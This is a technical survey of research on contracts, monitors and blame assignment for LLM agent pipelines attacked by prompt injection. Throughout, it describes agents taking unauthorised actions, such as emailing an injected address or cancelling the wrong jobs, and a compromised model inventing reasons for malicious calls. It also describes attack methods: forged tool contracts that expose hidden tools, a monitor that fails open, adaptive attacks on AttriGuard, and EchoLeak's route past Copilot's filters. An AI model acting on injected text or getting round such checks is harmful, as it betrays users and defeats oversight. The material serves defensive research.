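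In Safin and colleagues' pipeline, a token shows that someone with the signing secret approved the action. That is close to a blame label, but it doesn't identify the signer. The signatures use HMAC, in which the same secret both creates and checks a signature, so a valid token could have come from the Validator, someone who stole the secret, or the Executor that checks the token. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, instead attach a signed provenance record to every message between agents, which could at least show the route a message took. They report that this cut successful injections between agents by 91%.

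*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor whose contracts each contain an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent itself. When a check fails, ContrAgent reports the contract, the action, and whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. If the assumption failed, the agent is not bound by that contract's guarantee.

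But the environment includes the user's input, every tool result and all other agents, so a failed assumption could come from any of them. A rule about the mail's recipient is a guarantee because it concerns the planner's own call, so ContrAgent would blame the planner if it were broken. Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models, and their general rules cut attack success from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks the rules missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and the rest used legitimate values as arguments, much like Ben's address.

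| System | What a rejection identifies | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|
| PACT | Nothing beyond the block | None |
| APEX | The unjustified argument, or the text that the agent copied | None |
| Signed-token pipeline | Whether the token and the policy check passed | None |
| ContrAgent | The contract, the action and the part that failed | The agent or its environment |

A blame label would help because the same block can have different causes. Suppose PACT blocks an email because the recipient has a low-trust tag:

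| What happened | What an engineer should repair |
|---|---|
| The summarising agent passed on the page's address | The summarising agent, or the contract on its output |
| The planner invented an address | The planner |
| The planner reformatted the colleague's address, and the monitor failed to match it | The monitor's matching rules |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a log can record a page visit and a later email without showing whether the page, the user or the model supplied the recipient's address.

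Adding the label "planner" to PACT's verdict would be easy, but every failed check at the mail tool would then carry the same label. To distinguish the first two cases, the system would also need to report the argument's sources. Blaming the summarising agent would require a contract on that agent's output. PACT's tag is also an unordered set, so it can't show which component handled the address last. An ordered record of crossings, like the one in Amnesic, would show this. *BLADE* (2026), which draws on Findler and Felleisen's work, builds a "blame graph" of such handoffs, but uses it to diagnose failures, not to block calls.

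Assigning blame accurately also requires better provenance than blocking does. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic system inferred the correct source 77.4% of the time. When it is unsure about a recipient, it blocks the call, so the user's task fails but no attack gets through. Blame has no equally safe default. If the monitor can't tell where an address came from and reports the web page anyway, the engineer will look for an injection that may not exist.

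## Who writes the contracts, and what happens when a contract is wrong?

PACT blocks the attacker's address only if the contract marks the mail tool's recipient as a target. If the contract marked it as content, the monitor would let the address through and no check would fail. A boundary check reduces the need to trust the planner or the web page, but it requires trusting the contract, and therefore whoever wrote it.

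### Attacking the contract instead of the agent

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, studied what an attacker can do by changing contracts. Their target is a gate from their own earlier work that hides dangerous tools from the agent. An agent can't call a tool it can't see, even if it obeys every injected instruction. The gate reads four declarations about each tool:

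- its preconditions, meaning what must be available before it runs;
- its effects, meaning what it produces;
- its risk, which is low, medium or high;
- the authorisation it needs if its risk isn't low.

From these, the gate finds the lowest-cost sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal and shows the agent only the first tool. If that tool is high-risk and unauthorised, the gate hides it too.

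Suppose the user wants only a summary of an email. Sending mail doesn't help produce a summary, so the gate hides the mail tool. An attacker who relabels the tool as low-risk gains nothing, because the tool still isn't on the path to the goal. But if the attacker also changes the declaration so that the mail tool seems to need no preparation and to produce the summary itself, the gate picks it as the shortest route.

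This forgery worked on all eight high-risk tools in the test. Changing only the risk label failed in all 24 trials, but in a separate test it worked a quarter of the time, presumably where the tool was already on the path.

Iyer and Babu's defence, ContractGuard, checks the contracts before the gate reads them and adds a further check when a tool runs:

1. It rejects any contract without a trusted signature.
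2. It compares the four declarations with a trusted reference copy and restores any that differ.
3. When a tool runs, it discards any effect that the contract doesn't declare.

The table shows how often three attacks succeeded as the researchers added each check.

| Attack | No defence | Signatures | Reference copy added | Run-time check added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged shortcut to the goal | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
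| Signed contract that claims to grant a permission it shouldn't | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool that grants an undeclared permission when it runs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The researchers also searched 256 combinations of changes for each of the eight tools. Some combination worked against a partial defence on seven of the tools, but none worked against the full defence. An early version of ContractGuard failed this search because an attacker could keep a valid signature and delete the authorisation requirement. Tests with six hosted models showed the same pattern, and ContractGuard did not reduce the number of completed tasks when the contracts were honest.

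The perfect score follows largely from the design, since ContractGuard restores every declaration that the gate reads. The score also depends on the reference copy. If an attacker replaced that copy, ContractGuard would restore every contract to the attacker's version. An accidental error in the copy would also pass all three checks. The third check happens after the tool has run, so it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

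### The tool's supplier

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside suppliers offer tools, each with a name, a description and a list of arguments. The supplier knows the tool's code best but may be careless or hostile.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found that 9.93% didn't match. A language model made the comparisons, so the count depends on the model's accuracy. Most often, the description included something the code didn't do, which mainly causes failed tasks. Undeclared side effects are more dangerous. In the paper's example, a weather tool also stores the city that the user asked about and reports the query to an analytics service. Under a contract based on the description, the call would count as a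 harmless lookup.

*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found 3,449 cases where the description gave an argument the wrong meaning. Such a mistake could lead directly to the wrong role in a PACT contract.

MCP also lets suppliers attach safety annotations, such as a flag for destructive tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of a random sample of 2,766 tools had none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) counted annotations on 98,291 tools and found them in wide use, but annotations give only coarse hints about a whole call. For example, a flag on the mail tool can't express that a page may supply the body but not the recipient. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out that MCP's rules require the agent's software to distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server.

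### The operator and the user

The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, could write the contracts instead. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) designs contracts for agents that look for security holes in a client's website. It proves that if every action passes through a monitor, the monitor lets through only what the contract allows, however the model behaves. The guarantee explicitly excludes mistakes in writing the contract.

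Such mistakes are easy to make. In the paper's example, the client's letter permits tests on all subdomains of example.com, but it's unclear whether that includes a subdomain that leads to another company's servers. The operator has to decide, and the proof holds either way.

Later edits can also introduce errors into a contract. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, studied machine-enforced agreements for sharing data between companies. They made 90 separate edits to one agreement, and 75 changed what it permitted or required. Six of these reclassified a data field without changing the policy text, so a program that checked the text for risky changes passed all six. PACT's contracts could have the same weakness, because changing the recipient's role from target to content is a one-word edit that removes the protection.

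The user knows best who should get the summary but rarely writes a contract, so a system can ask the user for confirmation. Under MCP, the application that the user works in can ask before it forwards a call, or the tool's server can ask through that application. If the application doesn't support questions from servers, the server has to proceed or refuse without asking the user. According to *When Neither Side Confirms*, the MCP specification has no rule for which it should do. Having the model confirm on the user's behalf doesn't help, because an injection may have caused the confirmation.

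### How well can a model draft contracts?

Writing contracts by hand for hundreds of tools is slow, so researchers have tried using models to draft them. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave models different amounts of evidence about 100 invented tools and compared the drafts with contracts known to be correct.

| Evidence | Drafts that matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Name | 43% |
| Name and description | 44% |
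| The above and the argument schema | 54% |
| The above and documentation | 51% |
| The above and recorded runs, best model only | 77% |

The first four figures are averages over several models, and the last is for Claude Opus 4.8. Recorded runs helped because they show what a tool actually produces. For example, several models inferred that a calendar search returns a list of events, but the next tool in the task needed the identifier of one event.

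An exact match is a strict standard, since some differences are harmless. Babu and Iyer therefore used the drafts in a filter that shows an agent only the next tool it needs. A contract that is too strict hides that tool and stops the task, while one that is too loose reveals tools the agent doesn't need. When Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the contracts from documentation, the filter showed the right tool at 84.1% of steps. When the model also had recorded runs, the filter showed the right tool at every step, and agents completed 98% of tasks, compared with 99% using the correct contracts.

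Risk labels were less reliable. Without recorded runs, the models labelled only 63% to 67% of tools correctly. Babu and Iyer recommend that a person review the drafts, especially for tools that send, delete or share things.

PACT also drafts its contracts automatically, and assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments on 20 real tools. To see what mistakes would cost, Fan and colleagues introduced errors on purpose:

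| Error in the roles | Legitimate actions allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of roles wrong at random | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| 50% of roles wrong at random | 72% | 88% |
| Every target marked as content | 100% | 40% |
| Every content argument marked as target | 40% | 100% |

Random errors in the contracts did gradual damage, but consistent errors were much worse. Consistent errors are a risk when a model drafts the contracts, because a model that misunderstands one type of argument may repeat the mistake for every tool.

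Omitting an argument from a contract is one of the safer errors, because PACT blocks the call. But nothing compensates for a contract that gives a tool's output too much trust. If the browser tool's contract marked web pages as USER, PACT would treat the attacker's address as though the user had typed it.

Checking drafts by hand may be practical for a small set of tools. In a week-long trial of PACT with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes, or about five minutes per tool.

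Lee and Lee argue that an agent may draft a policy but must never be able to publish it. In their design, the publishing system accepts only a policy that carries a person's approval, and the agent cannot create that approval. An attacker can still influence the draft, for example by hiding an instruction in the data that the agent reads. A tool description could also carry such an instruction, so the reviewer has to check the contract against something other than the text that produced it.

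### What programs check when they call a model

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined the contracts that developers actually enforce. They studied 496 places where a program calls a model, in 40 popular open-source agent systems. A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so they needed an independent account of what each call requires. They used four separate model agents:

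1. The first read the code and described what the call had to achieve, without saying how the program currently did it.
2. The second saw only this description and derived the contract that the call needed.
3. The third saw only the code and extracted the contract that the program enforced.
4. The fourth compared the two contracts.

Human reviewers checked each stage, in full or on a sample, and made 17,428 judgements in total.

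About 82% of the calls had checks in code both before and after the model ran, but only 5.3% met their whole contract. Programs often checked a reply's format but not whether its content was acceptable, for example whether the model had chosen an available tool.

The study distinguishes three strengths of enforcement. A program can state a rule in the prompt, check it in code, or build a capability boundary, which makes the component unable to break the rule. Of the rules that needed a capability boundary, only 25% had one. Another 40% had a check in code and 8% had only an instruction in the prompt, which leaves about 27% with none of the three.

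A check can also allow an action when the check itself fails. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety check that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a policy. If the request to the model fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the check allows the call. Two later safeguards would block the call if the check reported an error, but it never reports one.

The researchers found 1,697 gaps between needed and enforced contracts and judged 290 of them exploitable, so the earlier figures don't mean that 95% of the calls are open to attack. For 114 of the 290, the missing rule would have stopped or narrowed the attack. The researchers grouped these 114 into 60 mechanisms and triggered 38 of them in tests.

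For each of the 38, they wrote a small patch that enforced the missing rule in code. The patches stopped the original attack in all 38 cases, but only 23 also blocked variants and related routes. The researchers also tried labelling untrusted text in the prompt for three mechanisms. One showed no harmful effect even without the label, and the label worked for one of the other two. Two cases are too few to estimate how often labels work, but they fit the earlier evidence that models rank their sources inconsistently.

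Of the 22 mechanisms that didn't trigger, 15 failed because the model or its provider's safety system declined. A developer who switched to another model could lose that protection without changing any code.

### A contract for every step

A contract can also come from the planner itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Contracts*, describe a system that takes away the planner's tools and has it write a short contract for each step instead:

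1. The planner states a goal, quotes the user's words that support it and sets limits, such as which folders the step may write to.
2. Ordinary code checks that the user really wrote those words and that the limits stay within fixed bounds.
3. A smaller, trusted model compares the goal with the user's messages and writes a tool call for the part that the user authorised.
4. The tool's output goes back to the planner, but the trusted model never sees it.

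The researchers compared intent contracts with a reviewer, played by the same small model, that could only approve or refuse commands the planner had written. In one test, they added an extra request to the planner's copy of the user's message. The system completed the user's real task in 27 of 30 runs with intent contracts, and in 16 of 30 with a reviewer that saw the planner's goal and quotation. It did not do the extra work in either setup. The reviewer had to refuse any command that mixed authorised and unauthorised work, whereas the trusted model could do the authorised part.

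Intent contracts did not reduce unauthorised actions in a test of 96 requests to cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Most of the requests were ambiguous about the target. Explaining an unfamiliar term in a repeat of the test led every system to act more often.

| Method | Runs with an unauthorised action, original requests | Runs with an unauthorised action, term explained |
|---|---|---|
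| Planner with its own tools | 15 of 96 | 14 of 96 |
| Reviewer that sees only the command | 10 of 96 | 25 of 96 |
| Reviewer that also sees the goal and quotation | 2 of 96 | 18 of 96 |
| Intent contracts | 10 of 96 | 29 of 96 |

The reviewer's count of 2 is low partly because it let the planner change something in only 9 runs, compared with 22 for intent contracts. When the term was explained, 40% to 49% of the runs in which the planner changed anything included a change it shouldn't have made, whichever method was used.

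The cause was how the planner read the request. If a user asks to cancel "my stale jobs" in a certain range, the planner decides which jobs those are and names them in the contract. The quotation is genuine and the goal is specific, but the trusted model can't check the system to see whose jobs they are. Telling it to decline when unsure changed almost nothing.

However, the contracts left a good record. In the first test, each of the 56 objects that the system changed, rightly or wrongly, appeared in the goal of the contract that led to the change, so an engineer could find a wrong choice by comparing the contract with the user's request. The method was slow, taking a median of 179 seconds per run, compared with 96 for the reviewer that saw the goal. The researchers did not test it against a planner trying to deceive the trusted model.

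### Blaming the contract

The indy rule gives a contract its own label, so a system can blame the contract when the contract's code makes a mistake. Gemini CLI's safety check closely resembles such a contract. If the model returns an empty reply and the check then allows a dangerous call, the check has treated a missing answer as permission. An error that named the check would point an engineer to the right code.

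A contract with a wrong condition is harder to identify. If the condition is too strict, a component that worked correctly gets the blame. For example, if the mail tool's contract wrongly marks the body as a target, the legitimate email fails the check, and a blame label would name the planner, even though it did what the user asked. Following the blame can still lead to the faulty contract, as it usually did in the 2023 study of mistaken type declarations, but only if a check fails.

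If the contract is too loose, no check fails, so the system assigns no blame. Someone has to notice that the email went to the wrong address and then compare the contract with what the user asked for.

A single label for the contract may also be too vague. The supplier might write the tool's description, a model might draft the roles from it, and the operator might approve the draft. It would make sense to label each condition with the party that approved it. This extends the indy rule and is not a feature of the systems described here. Each verdict would need its own evidence:

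| What went wrong | Party to blame | What the system must record |
|---|---|---|
| The tool did something its description left out | Supplier | The description at the time, and what the tool did |
| A draft gave an argument the wrong role | Whoever approved the draft | The draft, its source material and the approval |
| An edit loosened the contract | Whoever approved the edit | The version in force at each call, and the history of edits |
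| The check broke down and allowed the call | The check's developer | Whether the check ran, what it returned and any default it used |
| The planner misread the request | Planner | The user's words, and the planner's stated goal |

Parts of this record already exist. PACE, the monitor by Li and colleagues, fixes a call's arguments before checking them, gives each attempt an identifier and records each argument's origin separately. It also has a policy version number that increases whenever a contract, tool schema or permission changes. An engineer could use that number to find the contract that applied to a call, but would need an approval record like Lee and Lee's to find out who was responsible for the contract.

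The record must cover the calls the monitor allowed as well as those it blocked. If a loose contract let the summary go to the attacker, a log of only blocked calls would not include that email.

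## Who is to blame when an agent pipeline fails or is attacked?

A complete log can show that the summary went to the attacker's address, and that the address reached the planner from the web page by way of the summarising agent. That still leaves three questions, which people often run together under the word "blame":

- Which component broke its contract?
- Which component caused the email to go to the wrong address?
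- Who should change something to prevent a repeat?

A contract system identifies only who broke a contract. If the mail tool has the only contract in the pipeline, the system blames the planner, which controlled the recipient. But the email would probably have reached the colleague if the summarising agent had left out the attacker's address, so that agent helped cause the outcome without breaking any contract. The easiest fix may be up to someone else, such as the operator, who could give the planner a mail tool that sends only to addresses the user has chosen.

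### Would the failure have happened anyway?

Engineers who build pacemakers and cars have a similar problem. After an accident, the logs may show that several components behaved incorrectly, and a court may need to know which caused the damage. In *Causality Analysis in Contract Violation* (2010), Gössler, Le Métayer and Raclet proposed a formal way to connect a broken contract to its consequences. Gössler and Le Métayer's *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems* (2015) puts the central question as "what would have been the outcome if component C had behaved correctly?"

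This is a counterfactual test, because it compares what happened with something that didn't. Gössler and Aştefănoaei (2014), in *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, give a precise version. It needs a contract for each component, a log of what each one did, and a safety requirement P that the run violated. The contracts must be strong enough that P always holds if every component keeps its contract. To test a set of suspects I:

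1. Cut each suspect's log at the point where it first broke its contract.
2. Cut the other components' logs wherever they contain something that couldn't have happened if the suspects had behaved correctly.
3. Work out every way the run could have continued from there without any new violations.
4. If P holds in all of these continuations, the suspects' violations were a cause of the failure.

In symbols, the suspects are a cause if

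CS(tr, I) ⊆ P,

where tr is the log, CS(tr, I) is the set of alternative runs from step 3, and P stands for the set of runs that meet the requirement.

Step 2 matters because components react to one another. If the test corrected the summarising agent but left the rest of the log unchanged, the log would still show the planner sending mail to an address it had never received.

Gössler and Aştefănoaei prove that every cause includes at least one component that broke its contract, and that every violation of P has a cause. The second result relies on the contracts being strong enough together to guarantee P. If every component kept its contract and the email still went to the attacker, the contracts didn't guarantee the right recipient, and the engineer should look at whoever wrote or approved those contracts.

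### Two components fail at once

Gössler and Aştefănoaei give an example in which three processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. P1 must take it within 1 unit of time, P2 between times 3 and 4, and P3 at time 7 or later. Each may keep it for at most 1 unit. P2 and P3 break their contracts in both runs below.

| Run | What P2 does | What P3 does | Collision | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
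| First | Takes the resource at time 2, too early | Takes it at time 6, too early | P2 with P1 | P2 |
| Second | Takes it at time 3 but keeps it until time 6 | Takes it at time 6, too early | P3 with P2 | P2 and P3, each on its own |

In the first run, P3 arrives early but finds the resource free. P3 breaks its contract, but P1 and P2 would collide even if it didn't, so P3 isn't a cause of the collision.

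In the second run, P2 should have released the resource by time 4, and P3 should have waited until time 7. Either correction would have prevented the collision. P2 and P3 are therefore both to blame under the test, which doesn't divide the blame into shares.

Suppose the summarising agent's contract is to leave email addresses out of its summaries, and the planner's is to send mail only to the address the user chose. The mail example then works like the second run, because the attack makes both components break their contracts.

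- If the planner had kept its contract, the email would have gone to the colleague, whatever the summary contained.
- If the summarising agent had kept its contract, the planner would never have received the attacker's address. Step 2 removes the planner's bad call, and step 3 replaces it with a correct one.

Both components are causes. A contract system that stopped at the first failed check would have reported only the summarising agent.

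The verdict changes if either failure would have been enough by itself. Suppose two summarising agents read copies of the page, and a badly written contract lets the planner accept a corrected address from either of them. If both pass on the attacker's address, correcting one agent still leaves the planner with that address from the other. Only the two agents together count as a cause, so an engineer who tested components one at a time would clear them both.

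The test is also limited for language models because a contract describes which replies are acceptable but doesn't establish what a model would have replied. Step 3 assumes that every component behaves correctly from then on, but a real planner given a clean summary might still invent an address.

When the program is available, an engineer can run it again instead of reasoning about its log. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) takes this approach with conventional programs, replacing some of their actions and following what the changed programs would do. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for the same kind of evidence in agents. Because a model may answer differently each time, the engineer would need many reruns, which would show a change in the probability of failure instead of a yes or no.

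### Finding the culprit in a log

Few agent pipelines have contracts detailed enough for the formal test, so researchers have tried giving a language model the log of a failed run and asking it to identify the mistake. They call this task failure attribution.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test, a dataset called Who&When. It contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and people designed the other by hand. The tasks are general questions that require actions such as browsing the web and reading files.

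Their definition of the culprit is also counterfactual. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t, and let τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from replacing that mistake with a correct action and adjusting the later steps. The mistake is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ,ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

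Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these through discussion. A benchmark score therefore measures agreement with expert opinion about what a correction would have done.

Zhang and colleagues tried three methods: having a model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for the right step. On the hand-designed system, the best step score was only 8.8%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

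*DeFA* (2026) includes new results for the step-by-step method, using three different models on all 184 failures:

| Result | Right agent | Right step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| Step-by-step method in 2026, range over three models | 41–47% | 22–27% | 41–42% | 59–61% |

Models have become better at finding the exact step, but these results show no improvement in naming the agent. The comparison is rough because the 2025 scores average tests where the model had the correct answer to the task and tests where it didn't. The last column may be the most useful to an engineer. It shows that the method usually leads to the right part of the log, which someone still has to read.

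Specialised methods do better than simple prompts. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how a mistake spreads through later steps, and achieves the best step accuracy of the methods it compares on both parts of Who&When. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to turn each step into numbers, then finds the unusual step with a method that needs less computation. It also beats earlier methods that rely on a language model's judgment, while using much less computation. However, finding the step remains much harder than finding the agent, partly because of how guesses are scored. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a guess counts towards agent accuracy even if it picks the wrong one of that agent's turns.

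The larger improvement since 2025 is probably in the test data. *ReCast* (2026) describes a successor called Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its creators inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so the inserted error is known to have changed the outcome. *AgenTracer* (2025) had already used this method, and had also corrected steps in failed runs to see which correction led to success.

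These labels are more reliable than expert opinion, but the failures may be less realistic, as in the experiments with planted bugs. Real failures often involve several mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues report that experts had to choose the most serious one, which could be subjective.

### The same log, different culprits

Benchmarks also disagree about what counts as the culprit. *AgentRx* (2026) labels the first failure from which the run couldn't recover. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed. Applied to the mail example, with contracts on both the summarising agent and the planner, the definitions would give different answers:

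| Definition | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Summarising agent | Leaving out the address would have prevented the failure |
| First unrecoverable failure | Planner | Until it called the mail tool, it could still have used the colleague's address |
| All contributing steps | Both | Each passed on the attacker's address |

All three answers are reasonable. An accuracy score measures how often a method agrees with one definition, so a method that scores well on one benchmark may still be a poor guide for an engineer who needs a different kind of answer.

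None of these verdicts assigns blame to the web page. Who&When requires the annotator to name an agent, and its failures come from ordinary tasks without an attacker. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, annotators removed runs that failed only because of a service timeout, since no agent was at fault. A pipeline under attack might need a label for the source, the contract or the operator, and a model trained on these benchmarks would have had no examples of those labels to learn from.

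As *CatchBench* (2026) points out, this kind of evaluation also begins with a run that has already failed. By then, the email has gone.

### Testing what prompted a tool call

A system can instead look for the cause of a tool call before it runs. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, test whether the planner would still make the call if the outside text had less power to direct it. In the mail example, the test would go like this:

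1. The planner proposes an email to the attacker's address.
2. A language model rewrites the outside text to keep its facts but weaken its commands. "Send summaries to this address" becomes "The text states that summaries should be sent to this address." Anything that looks like code or a tool call becomes an ordinary sentence.
3. The planner receives the same conversation with the rewritten text, and proposes its next step again. Its own earlier actions stay the same, so differences from earlier in the run can't affect the comparison.
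4. If the planner proposes exactly the same call, the original call runs. If it no longer uses the mail tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If it uses the mail tool with different arguments, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's request.

He and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as the control effect of the outside text on a call c:

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

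Here p(c) is the probability of the call with the original text, and p₀(c) is its probability with text that can inform the planner but not steer it. Suppose the added sentence raises the probability of an email to the attacker from 1% to 80%. With natural logarithms, the control effect is about 4.4. If the original text raises the probability of the correct email only from 90% to 95%, the effect is about 0.05. These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard relies on a single replay.

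AttriGuard tests for causes by changing a component's input while leaving the component itself unchanged, whereas Gössler and Aştefănoaei's test for contracts replaces the component's bad behaviour with good behaviour. AttriGuard can therefore identify outside text as a cause, which a failure-attribution label can't do.

On AgentDojo, with four standard attacks, He and colleagues report these averages:

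| Model | Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success | Seconds per attacked task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | 165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 59.8% | 15.5% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CaMeL | 37.0% | 0% | 105 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AttriGuard | 54.4% | 0% | 41 |

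AttriGuard was much faster than CaMeL and completed more tasks, but it offers no proof of security. In a harder test, attackers knew how the defence worked and could revise each attack up to 200 times. They succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama, compared with 29.5% and 24.6% against the next-best defence for each model.

With GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting that only flattened code-like structures let through 12.2% of attacks. When the rewriting also changed commands to statements, no attacks got through.

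He and colleagues left 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases out of the test. Some needed no tool call. In others, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text, for example by completing a to-do list that an attacker could edit. The list would then cause the agent's actions, but the user had asked the agent to follow it.

### When legitimate information looks like an attack

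Users often delegate part of a decision. Someone might ask an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number, so the agent has to look it up. The banking tool's answer must then affect the payment, even though the user chose who should get it. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures of influence can distinguish this kind of delegation from an attack.

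They wrote 24 cases in which an action needed a value, such as an account number. The user supplied the value in one version and a legitimate tool supplied it in another, but the authorised action was the same. For comparison, they also created an unauthorised action, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice.

They scored these actions with a measure based on *CausalArmor* (2026), a defence that compares how strongly the user's request and the outside text each support an action. They had to reconstruct it from the paper's description. The measure removes each source in turn and calculates how much less likely the action becomes. A lower score means the action looks more like an attack.

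| Comparison | Average change, Llama as scorer | Average change, Gemma as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| The tool supplies the value instead of the user | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| The action is unauthorised instead of authorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |

Moving the value to the tool made the authorised action look more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless change affected the score more than switching to an unauthorised action did. The score still contained some information about attacks, but no cutoff separated authorised from unauthorised actions well. A cutoff that flagged no authorised actions caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised ones with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma.

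They also gave AttriGuard 240 authorised and 240 unauthorised calls, made by repeating the 24 cases:

| Outcome | Authorised calls | Unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|
| The replay produced the same call, so AttriGuard allowed it | 70 | 138 |
| Another model reviewed the call | 169 | 101 |
| That model blocked the call | 112 | 86 |
| Total blocked | 113 (47%) | 87 (36%) |

The reviewing model blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it reviewed and 66% of the authorised ones. But fewer unauthorised calls reached it, because the planner was more likely to propose them again in the replay. The difference between the totals could be due to chance, but AttriGuard clearly did not block unauthorised calls more reliably than authorised ones in this test.

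These results seem to conflict with AttriGuard's near-perfect scores. One reason is that the researchers supplied the calls themselves and chose cases where legitimate and malicious information arrive in the same way. When they let agents run 14 ordinary tasks with conflicting outside text, AttriGuard reduced unauthorised outcomes from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70. Runs with the authorised outcome rose from 38 to 47, though this increase could be due to chance.

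Results depended heavily on what the agent did after a block. In 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent later did what the user wanted. In all nine runs where it blocked an authorised action, the user's task failed. The tested version also had a flaw that could turn off the check for the next group of calls after a block. The flaw affected 18 of 168 calls, two of which had the unauthorised effect.

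AttriGuard is therefore more convincing as a defence than as a way to assign blame. To blame the web page for an email, an engineer needs evidence that the page influenced the choice of recipient and that nobody had allowed it to. A replay can provide evidence of influence, but permission has to come from the user's request or a recorded endorsement.

The planner's own explanation can't fill this gap. He and colleagues warn that a compromised model can invent a reason for a malicious call. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, treat a model's explanation as a set of claims to check. The agent has to state which tool it chose, what effect it expects and which outside sources it used, and a server compares these claims with its own records. For a payment, the rule is

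actual amount ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount authorised.

The system blocks a call if it finds a contradiction and sends the call to a person for review if a claim is uncertain. It then saves the result of each comparison and a digital fingerprint of the facts it used. An engineer could see from this record which rule allowed a call, without relying on the model's account of its own reasoning. In 96 contradictory scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, none of the calls got through.

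### When the attacker is anonymous

An attacker who hides text in a web page usually can't be found. That leaves several parties who might do something useful:

| Party | When it makes sense to blame them |
|---|---|
| The source | Someone can identify the author and restrict what they publish |
| The component that let the text through | Its contract covered the case, and it broke that contract |
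| The contract's author | Every component kept its contract, but the contracts allowed the attack |
| The operator | The operator combined tools and permissions in a way that made the attack possible |

Several of these can apply at once. In the mail example, the planner may have broken its contract while the operator also gave it more authority than it needed.

Sometimes the source of misleading text can be identified. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied coding agents that choose a package from a public registry. A publisher can add a false statement to its own package description, for example that a competitor has stopped developing its product. The statement contains no instruction, and the agent is supposed to use descriptions to choose, so checks for injections or undue influence have nothing to flag.

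Labeling each statement with its source didn't help. In one test, the agent chose the attacker's package in all 72 cases, with and without the labels. It repeated the publisher's name but still relied on the false claim.

Under their solution, a publisher has what they call standing to describe its own package, but not to say that someone else's has been abandoned. The registry already records who owns each package, so software can check standing without determining whether the statement is true. Using this check to decide which entries to change stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and affected none of 348 honest choices. Blaming the source is useful in this setting because the registry can identify the publisher and enforce a rule. The check can't stop a publisher from lying about its own package.

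### EchoLeak and the GitHub server

In 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An attacker could send an email that made the assistant reveal private information, and He and colleagues note that the victim didn't have to click on anything.

According to Aim Labs, the attack had to get past several protections. The email's wording avoided a filter for prompt injections. The assistant then put private data into a web link, in a format that another filter failed to remove. The browser's restrictions on outside websites didn't stop the data from being sent out, because the request went through a Microsoft service that they allowed.

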